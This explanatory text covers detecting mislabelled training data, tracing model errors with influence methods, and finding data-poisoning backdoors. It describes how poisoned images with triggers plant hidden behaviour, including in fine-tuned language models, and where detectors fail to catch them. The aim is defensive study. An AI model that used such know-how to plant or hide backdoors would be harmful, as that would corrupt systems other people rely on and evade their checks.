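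The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average. They confirmed 275 of 307 in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips, but only 54 of 275 in CIFAR-10. The estimated share of wrong labels averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

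Checking only flagged examples cannot show how many errors a detector missed, so experts also reviewed a smaller sample of ImageNet, with one flagged and one unflagged image from almost every category. They spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for crowd workers, and found errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because confident learning had left 89% of the images unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. At that rate, the unflagged images would contain about 7,100 errors beyond the 2,916 that crowd workers confirmed, which puts recall below 30%. More than half of the errors in the unflagged sample were in images that showed both the labelled object and one from another category, so those labels were incomplete rather than plainly false.

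Label errors in a test set can also hide a model's faults. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on mislabelled images whose labels people could correct. The model that ranked first under the original labels fell to 29th under the corrected ones, and the last-placed model rose to first. Some models had apparently scored well on the original labels by learning the annotators' systematic mistakes.

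### Rare examples and wrong ones

Several of the false alarms in the audit were unusual pictures with correct labels. One showed an airplane from inside the cockpit, looking out over the runway, and another showed only a small part of a sewing machine. Northcutt and colleagues found that confident learning wrongly flagged sarcastic online reviews because the simple text model they used could not recognise sarcasm.

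Vitaly Feldman's definition of memorisation, written as a score, shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. Triantafillou and colleagues give it as

mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, f trained on D without example i]

Here x_i is the input, y_i its given label and f a trained model. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose 99% of models trained with an ordinary photograph of an airplane predict its given label, as do 98% of models trained without it. Its score is then 0.01. For a ship labelled "frog", the figures might be 98% and 1%, for a score of 0.97. For the cockpit view, they might be 97% and 10%, for a score of 0.87, although its label is correct. The score is therefore high both for mislabelled examples and for rare examples with correct labels.

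Confident learning faces a similar difficulty. A model that fits all its training data makes the first probability nearly 1, so the score depends almost entirely on the second, which out-of-sample predictions approximate. The thresholds keep a rare example from being flagged if the models' predictions for it are uncertain, but not if the models confidently predict another class, as they may for a cockpit view full of grass and runway. Loss ranking and area under the margin also tend to flag rare examples, since a network learns those late too.

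A cleaner that removes everything with a high score can therefore do damage that is hard to notice. Suppose 50 of 5,000 airplane pictures are cockpit views and the cleaner discards 40 of them. The new model may fail on most cockpit views while its overall accuracy on airplanes falls by at most about 1 percentage point. Triantafillou and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Feldman and others argue that some memorisation is necessary for learning. If a kind of input appears only once or twice in the training data, the model has no other examples of it to learn from. Developers can reduce the risk by having people check the flagged examples and by measuring accuracy separately on rare kinds of input.

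### Precision and recall on real errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors on four sets of real labelling errors. Two come from CIFAR-10N, for which three people labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. One uses the majority label, and the other uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one. The other two sets, Clothing1M and Food-101N, contain images and labels gathered from the web. Each detector flagged exactly as many examples as were mislabelled, so precision and recall are equal. The table gives this value as a percentage.

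| Detector | CIFAR-10N, majority label | CIFAR-10N, worst label | Clothing1M | Food-101N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.0 | 40.2 | 38.3 | 18.5 |
| Loss after the last pass | 66.1 | 84.2 | 67.7 | 56.2 |
| Confident learning (prune by class) | 62.6 | 83.5 | 61.6 | 55.3 |
| Area under the margin | 76.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 62.3 |
| Dataset cartography | 74.8 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 66.9 |

All the detectors do far better than chance, and the two that average over training do best on every set. Pickler and colleagues' combination, the margin of cartography's average probabilities, did slightly better still on all but Food-101N. Scores are higher on artificial noise, with area under the margin reaching 93% on CIFAR-10 with 20% random errors. Loss ranking does well here partly because the researchers chose the length of training by accuracy on held-out data, so training stopped before the models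 had fitted every wrong label. The researchers also assumed that the number of errors was known in advance, which developers would not know in practice.

Li and colleagues used detectors that set the number of examples to flag, so precision and recall can differ. Their confident-learning runs used networks pretrained on ImageNet. The recall figures below are calculated from the share of examples flagged, the precision and the true share of errors.

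| Training labels | Wrong labels | Confident learning: precision / recall | Gradient detector: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 8.3% | 92% / 64% | 93% / 51% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 16.5% | 94% / 82% | 96% / 68% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 39.4% | 93% / 81% | 97% / 72% |
| CIFAR-100N (100 categories) | 41.3% | 84% / 70% | 96% / 45% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 46% / 48% | 74% / 50% |

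Confident learning finds most human labelling errors in CIFAR images but does much worse on web labels. In a sample of 5,000 Food-101N images, about 960 are mislabelled. Confident learning flags about 990 images, but only about 460 of them are mislabelled. A forget set built from these flags would contain more correctly labelled examples than mislabelled ones and leave about half of the errors in the retain set.

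Recall can be lower still. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tests confident learning on scanned documents against a human review of all 40,000 test pages, which found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of them. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Across eleven models, it underestimated the error rate by a factor of two to six.

Systematic errors are one likely reason for such failures. If annotators regularly put one kind of document in the wrong category, a model learns the mistake from some documents and repeats it on others, so its out-of-sample predictions match the wrong labels. The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues shows the same effect under controlled conditions. Confident learning found 86% of the errors when 20% of CIFAR-100 labels were randomly wrong. When all the errors in a class moved to the same wrong category, it found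 37%, while area under the margin found 78%. Developers who use any of these detectors therefore need to check a random sample of the unflagged examples by hand, because the flags alone don't give a reliable estimate of how many errors remain.

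## How is a wrong prediction traced to training examples?

Detectors such as confident learning search a whole training set for suspicious examples. Developers often start instead from one input that the model gets wrong and want to know which training examples caused the error. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. The estimate for each example is called its influence score.

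The most direct approach is to drop one example, retrain, and see whether the loss on the wrong prediction changes. Testing every training image in CIFAR-10 this way would take 50,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a formula from robust statistics that estimates the change in loss from removing each example, using a single trained model.

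### Deriving the influence function

A network's adjustable weights are also called its parameters, and this section uses that name because each training example will have a weight too. Let θ be the parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over all n training examples. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the list of a loss's slopes. The Hessian, H, is a square table of how fast each entry in the gradient of R changes as each parameter changes. It measures the curvature of the loss surface, so its values are large where the surface is a narrow valley and small where it is almost flat.

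Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ at which R is lowest. The gradient of R is zero there. Now give example z slightly more weight by adding ε times its loss to the average. The lowest point shifts by some amount Δ, and the gradient of the new total is zero at the new point:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If the shift is small, the first term is approximately HΔ, because the gradient of R starts at zero and the Hessian gives its rate of change. The second term already contains the small number ε, so using the old parameters in it makes little difference. This gives

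HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, divides an example's gradient by the curvature in each direction. A gradient of a given size therefore moves the parameters farther in flat directions than in sharply curved ones. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training examples, whose loss would rise if the parameters moved.

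Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so dropping z means setting ε to −1/n. To find the effect on the wrong prediction, z_test, multiply the shift in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on that prediction:

change in loss from dropping z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the products. A negative result means that dropping z should lower the loss on the wrong prediction, so z helped cause the error. A positive result means that z was helping to reduce that loss.

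### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model fits a single parameter θ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 14 by squared error, so L(z, θ) = (z − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 5. The gradient of the loss on 14 is 2(θ − 14), or −18 at θ = 5. The second derivative of every example's loss is 2, so H is also 2. The estimated shift from dropping 14 is (1/4) × (1/2) × (−18) = −2.25, which moves the fit from 5 to 2.75. Refitting without 14 gives 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

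The estimated shift has the right direction but is only three quarters of the correct size, because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples and dropping 14 removes a quarter of it. Without 14, the curvature is 1.5 and the gradient at θ = 5 is 4.5, so the correct shift is −4.5 / 1.5 = −3. For a mean, the estimated shift is always (n − 1)/n of the true one, so with 50,000 examples it would be only 0.002% too small.

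Suppose the correct answer for a new input is 2. The model predicts 5, so its loss is 9. The influence function gives these estimates:

| Example dropped | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| 3 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| 1 | +6.0 | +9.8 |

The first estimate is impossible because it would make a squared error negative. The formula assumes the loss keeps falling at its current slope, but the slope shrinks as the prediction approaches the correct answer. The four examples are still in the right order, so a developer can tell which to inspect first.

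### Using the formula on real models

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid computing it in full. For each wrong prediction, they approximate the vector H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once, using an iterative method whose steps each take about as much computation as a gradient. Scoring a training example then requires only its gradient and one dot product with that vector.

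The derivation also assumes that the loss surface is a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss surface has many low points, and developers usually stop training before they reach one. The surface may also curve downwards in some directions, which makes the inverse Hessian misleading. Koh and Liang correct for this by adding a positive constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping.

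"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" compares its estimates of how removing a training example changes the test loss with the results of actual retraining on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple model with a bowl-shaped loss surface, the estimates closely matched the true changes for the 500 most influential examples. For a small network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished converging, the correlation between estimated and true changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples.

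Koh and Liang also used the method to find a fault they had created on purpose. They trained a logistic regression model on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a hospital would readmit them. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data.

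The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang picked one misclassified child at random and computed influence scores for all the training patients. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted contributed to the error, while the fourth reduced it. Koh and Liang thus traced the error to unrepresentative data. A search for wrong labels would have missed this cause because all four records were correct.

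### Self-influence and the spam experiment

Developers can also use the formula without a wrong prediction to trace, by putting the training example itself in place of z_test. The result, called self-influence, estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had not trained on it. In the example with four numbers, the number 14 has a self-influence of 40.5, and the others have at most 8.

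Self-influence is closely related to Feldman's memorisation score, but it measures the change in the loss rather than in the probability of the label, and estimates that change without retraining. Both can be high for rare examples with correct labels.

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on Enron1, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, with 4,147 emails for training and 1,035 for testing. They flipped a random 10% of the training labels, then simulated a person who checks the training emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped labels. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different flipped labels. Checking by self-influence found the flipped labels and restored test accuracy with fewer checks than starting with the highest loss or checking at random. They presented the results as curves and gave no detection rates in the text.

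Self-influence may have done better than loss because it also reflects how little the other emails constrain the model on the words in the email being checked. For logistic regression, self-influence is proportional to a measure of this multiplied by the square of the probability that the model gives to the opposite label, while loss reflects only that probability. However, the test favoured the method, because logistic regression satisfies the derivation's assumptions and the errors were random, unlike many human labelling errors.

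### Following the training run with TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method, TracIn, estimates how much the loss on a prediction changed each time the model trained on a particular example. One training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), so the loss on z_test falls by about

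η × ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

If the loss gradients for a training example z and the test example point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step on z should lower the loss on the test example. Adding up these products over all the steps that used z estimates its share of the total fall in that loss during training.

The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) states that this calculation assumes training on one example at a time, which would be far too slow in practice. The practical version adds up the products at a few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states that examples with unusually large gradients can also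 receive inflated scores.

TracIn does not measure the effect of dropping an example. Suppose the model fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 14 starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.01, and the correct answer for the new input is again 2. At the start, 14 pulls the fit up towards 2, so its product is +1.12. Once the fit reaches 5, the same example keeps it too high, and the product is −1.08. If these were the only two checkpoints, the score would be 0.04, which suggests that 14 hardly matters, although dropping it would correct the final prediction. A developer who used only the later checkpoint would correctly identify 14 as harmful.

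### Learning from many training runs

A datamodel learns the effect of the training data from experiments. Andrew Ilyas and others introduced the method in 2022. They train many models on different random subsets of the data and record how each model does on the prediction of interest. They then fit a linear formula that adds up one number for every example in the subset:

predicted output = b + Σ a_i, summed over the examples i in the subset

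The fitted number a_i is the influence score of example i. For example, among the six possible pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 14, the mean of a pair is 8 on average if it includes 14 and 2 if it does not, so 14 has the largest effect. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the loss surface, but training enough models can take a great deal of compute.

TRAK, introduced in 2023, avoids most of these training runs by using gradients. It computes every example's gradient in several trained models, compresses the gradients by random projection and uses them in a simplified influence calculation. EK-FAC, another common method, keeps the original influence function but approximates each layer's Hessian using much smaller matrices. Both methods can reuse most of their computation for further predictions.

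### Are influence estimates reliable in deep networks?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with retraining in networks of increasing size. For each network, they chose two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each image, they dropped the 40 most influential training examples one at a time and trained the model further. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. All these networks used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

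| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (about 2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Estimates were good for the smallest network and poor for the deepest. They were also better with weight decay: on a very small network for classifying flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with it and 0.51 without it. On ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images Basu and colleagues tried. Each figure in the table comes from a single test image, so small differences between networks may be chance, but the decline with depth on MNIST is large.

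Some of the disagreement comes from the retraining. Dropping one of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images may have almost no effect. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more passes over all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing a single example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, accept that influence functions often fail to predict retraining but argue that they accurately answer another question. They divide the disagreement into five parts:

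- Retraining from a new random start can lead to a different low point on the loss surface, while the influence function describes only the area around the current one.
- Damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the current ones.
- If the original training stopped early, a retrained model also changes because it has trained for longer.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
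- The calculation with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

In their experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement, and the last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. This conflicts with Basu and colleagues' explanation that the failures occur partly because the straight-line approximation becomes less accurate as curvature increases in deeper networks. Random starts cannot explain the low correlations in the table either, because Basu and colleagues continued training from the trained parameters. The likely remaining causes are damping and unfinished training.

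Bae and colleagues define a replacement for retraining, the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the model that results from giving one example less weight while penalising changes to the current model's predictions and parameters. Influence estimates closely match this model in many networks where they don't match retraining. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough to find influential or mislabelled examples.

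The reply is convincing if a developer wants a list of examples to inspect, since a person can then check whether each one is faulty. It is less convincing if the developer wants to know whether retraining without those examples will correct the prediction, because the estimate describes a small adjustment to the existing model, and a model retrained from scratch may behave differently.

### Exact influence with MAGIC

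*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) showed how to accurately predict the results of retraining deep networks. The method gives every training example a weight of 1 and computes how the loss on one prediction would respond to a small change in each weight. It works backwards through the entire training run, finding how each step's examples affected the parameters and how those parameters affected the final loss. Adding up these contributions gives the exact derivative of the loss with respect to each example's weight, so the method needs no approximate Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum of the training loss.

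Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the question to how a particular model would have turned out with different data but the same starting parameters and order of examples. They did this because no attribution method can explain differences between models that come from chance in training. This question suits debugging, where developers usually want to explain a fault in one model.

MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining the model without each one, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual losses. The rank correlation between them, averaged over test examples, is called the linear datamodeling score. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TRAK and similar methods, because they were designed to predict the average result over many training runs. MAGIC's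 scores fell as more data was removed, because a linear estimate becomes less accurate further from the original training set.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, later repeated the CIFAR-10 test with ten random starting points and got slightly lower scores (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). The average score was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a small language model that they fine-tuned on short stories, the scores were above 0.99 in both cases.

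These results show that deep networks can respond predictably to the removal of a small random part of their data, so the low scores of earlier methods don't mean that attribution is impossible. But to use MAGIC, developers must be able to reproduce the training run, and the training procedure must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of examples have similarly small effects on the derivatives. Many standard procedures are not smooth and need adjusting. One workaround is to begin the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but this misses the effect of data used earlier.

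The other obstacle is computing time. MAGIC takes three to five times as long to explain one prediction on CIFAR-10 as it takes to train the model. This is much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single prediction, but MAGIC needs a new backward calculation for each additional prediction. Chen and colleagues tried to explain 500 predictions with fewer calculations. With 1% of the data removed, their best method scored 0.45 with 100 calculations and 0.34 with 50. Other researchers have begun to use exact influence where they need only a few calculations. *GUILD* (2026), for example, uses MAGIC to choose training data for systems that learn by imitating demonstrations.

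An accurate score also doesn't guarantee that a person will understand why an example matters. In a controlled test on small language models, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with high influence scores were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question. The study tested approximate influence functions, not MAGIC, so it does not show whether exact scores would be easier to interpret.

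### Why scores for single examples may not add up

A repair usually removes a group of examples, and most methods estimate the group's effect by adding up the scores of its members. This sum can be far off even for a mean. Dropping both 3 and 14 from the four numbers lowers the mean from 5 to 1.5, a change of −3.5, but the influence estimates add up to −1.75. In general, when k of the n examples are dropped, the estimate for a mean is (n − k)/n of the true change, which is half when half the examples are dropped.

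*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order correction to the influence formula for groups of training examples. For linear models, the correction brought estimates closer to the results of retraining without the group, across groups of different sizes and types. Estimating a group's influence is harder in deep networks because examples can interact in more complicated ways.

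*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error in adding up scores. The scores for individual examples may be inaccurate, or the examples' combined effect may differ from the sum of their scores even if every score is correct. The second error can occur when two examples teach a model the same thing, like the identical photographs in the Data Shapley example, or when they have a strong effect only in combination. Better influence estimates reduce the first kind of error but cannot remove the second. Ilyas is a coauthor, so this criticism comes from within research on exact influence.

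Backdoors are hard to trace by estimating the effect of removing each image separately, because removing any one of the images that share a trigger barely changes the model. Even the sum of their separate effects may be close to zero, although removing all the images together would remove the backdoor. MAGIC's high scores don't rule out this failure, because Ilyas and Engstrom tested it on random subsets, which would usually contain only a few of the images that share a trigger. The difficulty also arises in practice. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in tests on known attacks, ordinary EK-FAC and TRAK scores often failed to identify the poisoned images behind a wrong prediction.

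## How are deliberately hidden poisons found?

Methods for detecting labelling errors look for examples that disagree with the rest of the data, but an attacker can avoid creating such examples. In attacks such as Witches' Brew, the poisoned images have correct labels. Even when the labels are wrong, confident learning can miss them if the poisoned examples share a trigger, because models trained on the other parts of the data may have learned the trigger and predict the same wrong label.

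An attack may also need few poisoned examples and leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 with as few as 250 poisoned images. The resulting networks classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, the same as networks trained on clean data, but put about 90% of images with the trigger in the attacker's class. Language models behave similarly. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) 12 models on 1,000 ordinary examples and about ten poisoned ones. The poisoned models' scores on three standard tests differed from those of the original models by an average of one percentage point.

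### Spectral signatures

In a white-corner attack, the "airplane" class contains real airplanes and, for example, ships with white corners. The network relies on the corner to classify the ships as airplanes, so it tends to shift their features in a common direction. The spectral signature method looks for this shift:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each training image's features from one of the last layers.
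2. Take all the images with one label and subtract their average features from the features of each.
3. Find the direction v along which these centred features spread most, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition.
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction: score = ((features − average) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and retrain.

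Suppose a class has 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, and the network describes each image with two features. Within each group, both features have a variance of 1. The groups have the same average for the first feature, but their averages for the second differ by 9. Across the whole class, the variance is 1 for the first feature and about 7.7 for the second, so v points along the second. An image at the centre of the poisoned group scores about 67, and one at the centre of the clean group scores about 0.7.

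Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. In the example, ε is 1/11, so the squared distance of 81 exceeds the required minimum of 66. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, the minimum would be 600. The method can also work at shorter distances, but without this guarantee.

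In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the triggers were small marks, some just a single pixel. Adding poisoned car images to the "cat" class raised the largest singular value, which measures spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. After removal and retraining, the network's error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation failed on the raw pixels because ordinary variation between photographs hid the trigger. The method therefore depends on the network having learned the backdoor.

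Developers must also estimate how many images are poisoned, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. If they correctly estimate 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. Even if it finds all 500 poisoned images, they make up less than 7% of the images removed.

The spectral signatures method can fail when the poisoned images have features similar to those of clean images in the same class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to search specified in advance. The method flagged 135 images for each pair of classes, but for most pairs none of the flagged images was poisoned. Researchers still use spectral signatures, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code.

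### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. In one test, the attacker put a sticky note on pictures of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". The network gives that label to real speed-limit signs because of their own features, but to the poisoned pictures because they combine the features of a stop sign with the note.

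One method records the outputs, or activations, of the network's last hidden layer for every training example. For each class separately, it compresses each example's activations to a few numbers and divides the examples into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeats until the centres stop moving. In tests of the method, k-means put poisoned and clean examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time.

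Because k-means always produces two clusters, developers still have to decide whether either one is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests:

- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- Measure how clearly the clusters separate, using a number called the silhouette score. Above about 0.10 to 0.15, the smaller cluster is suspicious.
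- Train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If it calls 90 of 100 "speed limit" pictures stop signs and only eight speed limits, the cluster is probably poisoned.

The last test requires more training, but it also suggests the correct label. The first two assume that poisoned examples make up less than half of the class, and all three depend on poisoned and clean examples separating in the last hidden layer. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that they do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. However, spectral signatures detected such triggers in experiments by Tran and colleagues, who also found that the two groups overlapped on simpler statistics, such as the length of each feature vector.

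### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and others introduced in 2019, examines the model instead of the training data. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. In a normal model, that change is usually large. In a model with a white-corner backdoor, three white pixels might be enough for "airplane" while every other class requires changing hundreds of pixels. An unusually small change for one class suggests a backdoor, and the change approximates the trigger.

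Reconstructing a trigger requires some clean images but no poisoned ones, so developers can do it without the model's original training data. If they have that data, they can search it for images that contain the reconstructed pattern. The method relies on the trigger being small, so it may miss a pattern spread across the whole image. It also cannot find an attack like Witches' Brew, which has no shared trigger to reconstruct.

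### Tracing an observed attack

Developers have more evidence once they have seen an attack succeed, because they know at least one input that the model gets wrong. Shawn Shan and others developed poison forensics for this situation in 2022. It groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, approximately removes one group's influence and checks how this affects the wrong prediction. If the attack doesn't depend on a group, the method rules that group out and divides the remaining examples further. The grouping has to keep poisoned examples together, because half of them may be enough to keep a backdoor working. *UTrace* (2024) addresses the same problem in collaborative learning, where several parties train a model without sharing their data.

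*Delta-Influence*, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, starts from a single affected input and uses influence scores. Instead of ranking training examples by these scores directly, Li and colleagues measure how the scores change when they alter the input. Suppose the model classifies a ship with a white corner as an airplane. The method pairs the picture with a random label instead of "airplane" and also blurs, rotates or recolours it. Poisoned images that supported the answer "airplane" don't support the new label, so their scores fall sharply. Li and colleagues call this "influence collapse". For training image i and alteration j,

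change(i, j) = score of i for the altered input − score of i for the original input

A positive score here means the training image supports the label paired with the input. Some alterations may also lower the scores of clean images, so the method flags an image only if nearly all the alterations lower its score by more than a set threshold.

For a corner patch in CIFAR-10, changing both the label and the picture worked better than changing either alone. Changing both found 99.1% of the poisoned images with 17.6% precision. Changing only the label found 97.5% with 4.0% precision, and changing only the picture found 68.9% with 14.4% precision.

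Li and colleagues tested three attacks. One used a visible corner patch, and another used a frequency trigger, an imperceptible pattern spread over the whole image. Both of these also changed the images' labels. The third was Witches' Brew. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, the patch attack poisoned 350 images and the other two poisoned 125 each. The five rival detectors were spectral signatures, activation clustering, a classifier trained to recognise unusual frequency patterns, and influence scores from TRAK and EK-FAC. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages.

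| Detector | CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | CIFAR-100, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.3 / 88.3 | 1.4 / 96.8 | 3.6 / 88.3 | 0.5 / 78.4 | 0.3 / 35.2 | 1.3 / 82.6 |
| Activation clustering | 2.2 / 99.1 | 2.1 / 93.4 | 2.2 / 94.9 | 0.6 / 100 | 0.3 / 55.2 | 1.6 / 96.3 |
| Frequency classifier | 0.4 / 3.2 | 10.2 / 93.6 | 8.0 / 72.3 | 0.1 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 78.4 | 5.3 / 85.7 |
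| TRAK | 1.4 / 70.6 | 1.0 / 49.8 | 1.9 / 93.6 | 0.5 / 96.8 | 0.2 / 48.0 | 1.4 / 100 |
| EK-FAC | 2.9 / 100 | 0.8 / 17.4 | 2.8 / 67.1 | 0.9 / 96.8 | 0.4 / 47.2 | 3.2 / 70.0 |
| Delta-Influence | 13.3 / 100 | 3.3 / 19.4 | 17.6 / 99.1 | 2.9 / 100 | 2.1 / 62.4 | 37.3 / 96.9 |

Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged images and counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate fell below 5%. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases. Activation clustering and EK-FAC, the next best methods, each succeeded in three.

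A method that finds nearly all the poisoned images can also flag many clean ones. Activation clustering found 99.1% of the images with the frequency trigger in CIFAR-10, but it flagged about 22,500 images in total, nearly half the training set. Delta-Influence found all 500 poisoned images and flagged about 3,800 in total. It had the highest precision in five of the six cases, but even so, most of the images it flagged were clean.

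Recall can also be a poor guide to whether a repair will work. In a test on CIFAR-10 with the Witches' Brew attack, Delta-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but retraining without the images it flagged reduced the attack success rate to zero. Removing only the other 80.6% left the rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned images caused nearly all of the effect. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because the successful removal also took out roughly 2,800 clean images, some of which may have contributed to the wrong prediction. The other removal took out no clean images.

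The third dataset was Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Delta-Influence again removed all three attacks. EK-FAC did too, but it flagged more clean images, and the model retrained after it removed the patch attack was 68.7% accurate, compared with 79.7% for Delta-Influence. Knowing five affected inputs instead of one raised Delta-Influence's precision on the patch attack from 49.0% to 66.7%, but knowing ten barely changed it further.

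The search has to start from an input that the attack affects after training. When Li and colleagues instead started from a known poisoned training image in the CIFAR-10 Witches' Brew test, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They tuned each detector's settings on validation data, which may be harder for developers who don't know what kind of attack they face.

### Can a backdoor be distinguished from a natural feature?

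Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no detector can work on every attack, because a trigger can be the same kind of feature as those that occur naturally in the data. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures with hats as cats. Each training picture was at least somewhat plausible, and the model learned to treat a hat as a sign of a cat, as it might treat whiskers.

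Some triggers arise without an attacker. A model trained on the unaltered ImageNet data can classify a picture as "tennis ball" after someone adds a small tennis ball to it, and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures makes models more likely to answer "deer". A detector that looks only for patterns with a strong effect on the answer cannot distinguish the hats from the antlers. That would require a precise description of which patterns belong in natural photographs, which nobody has.

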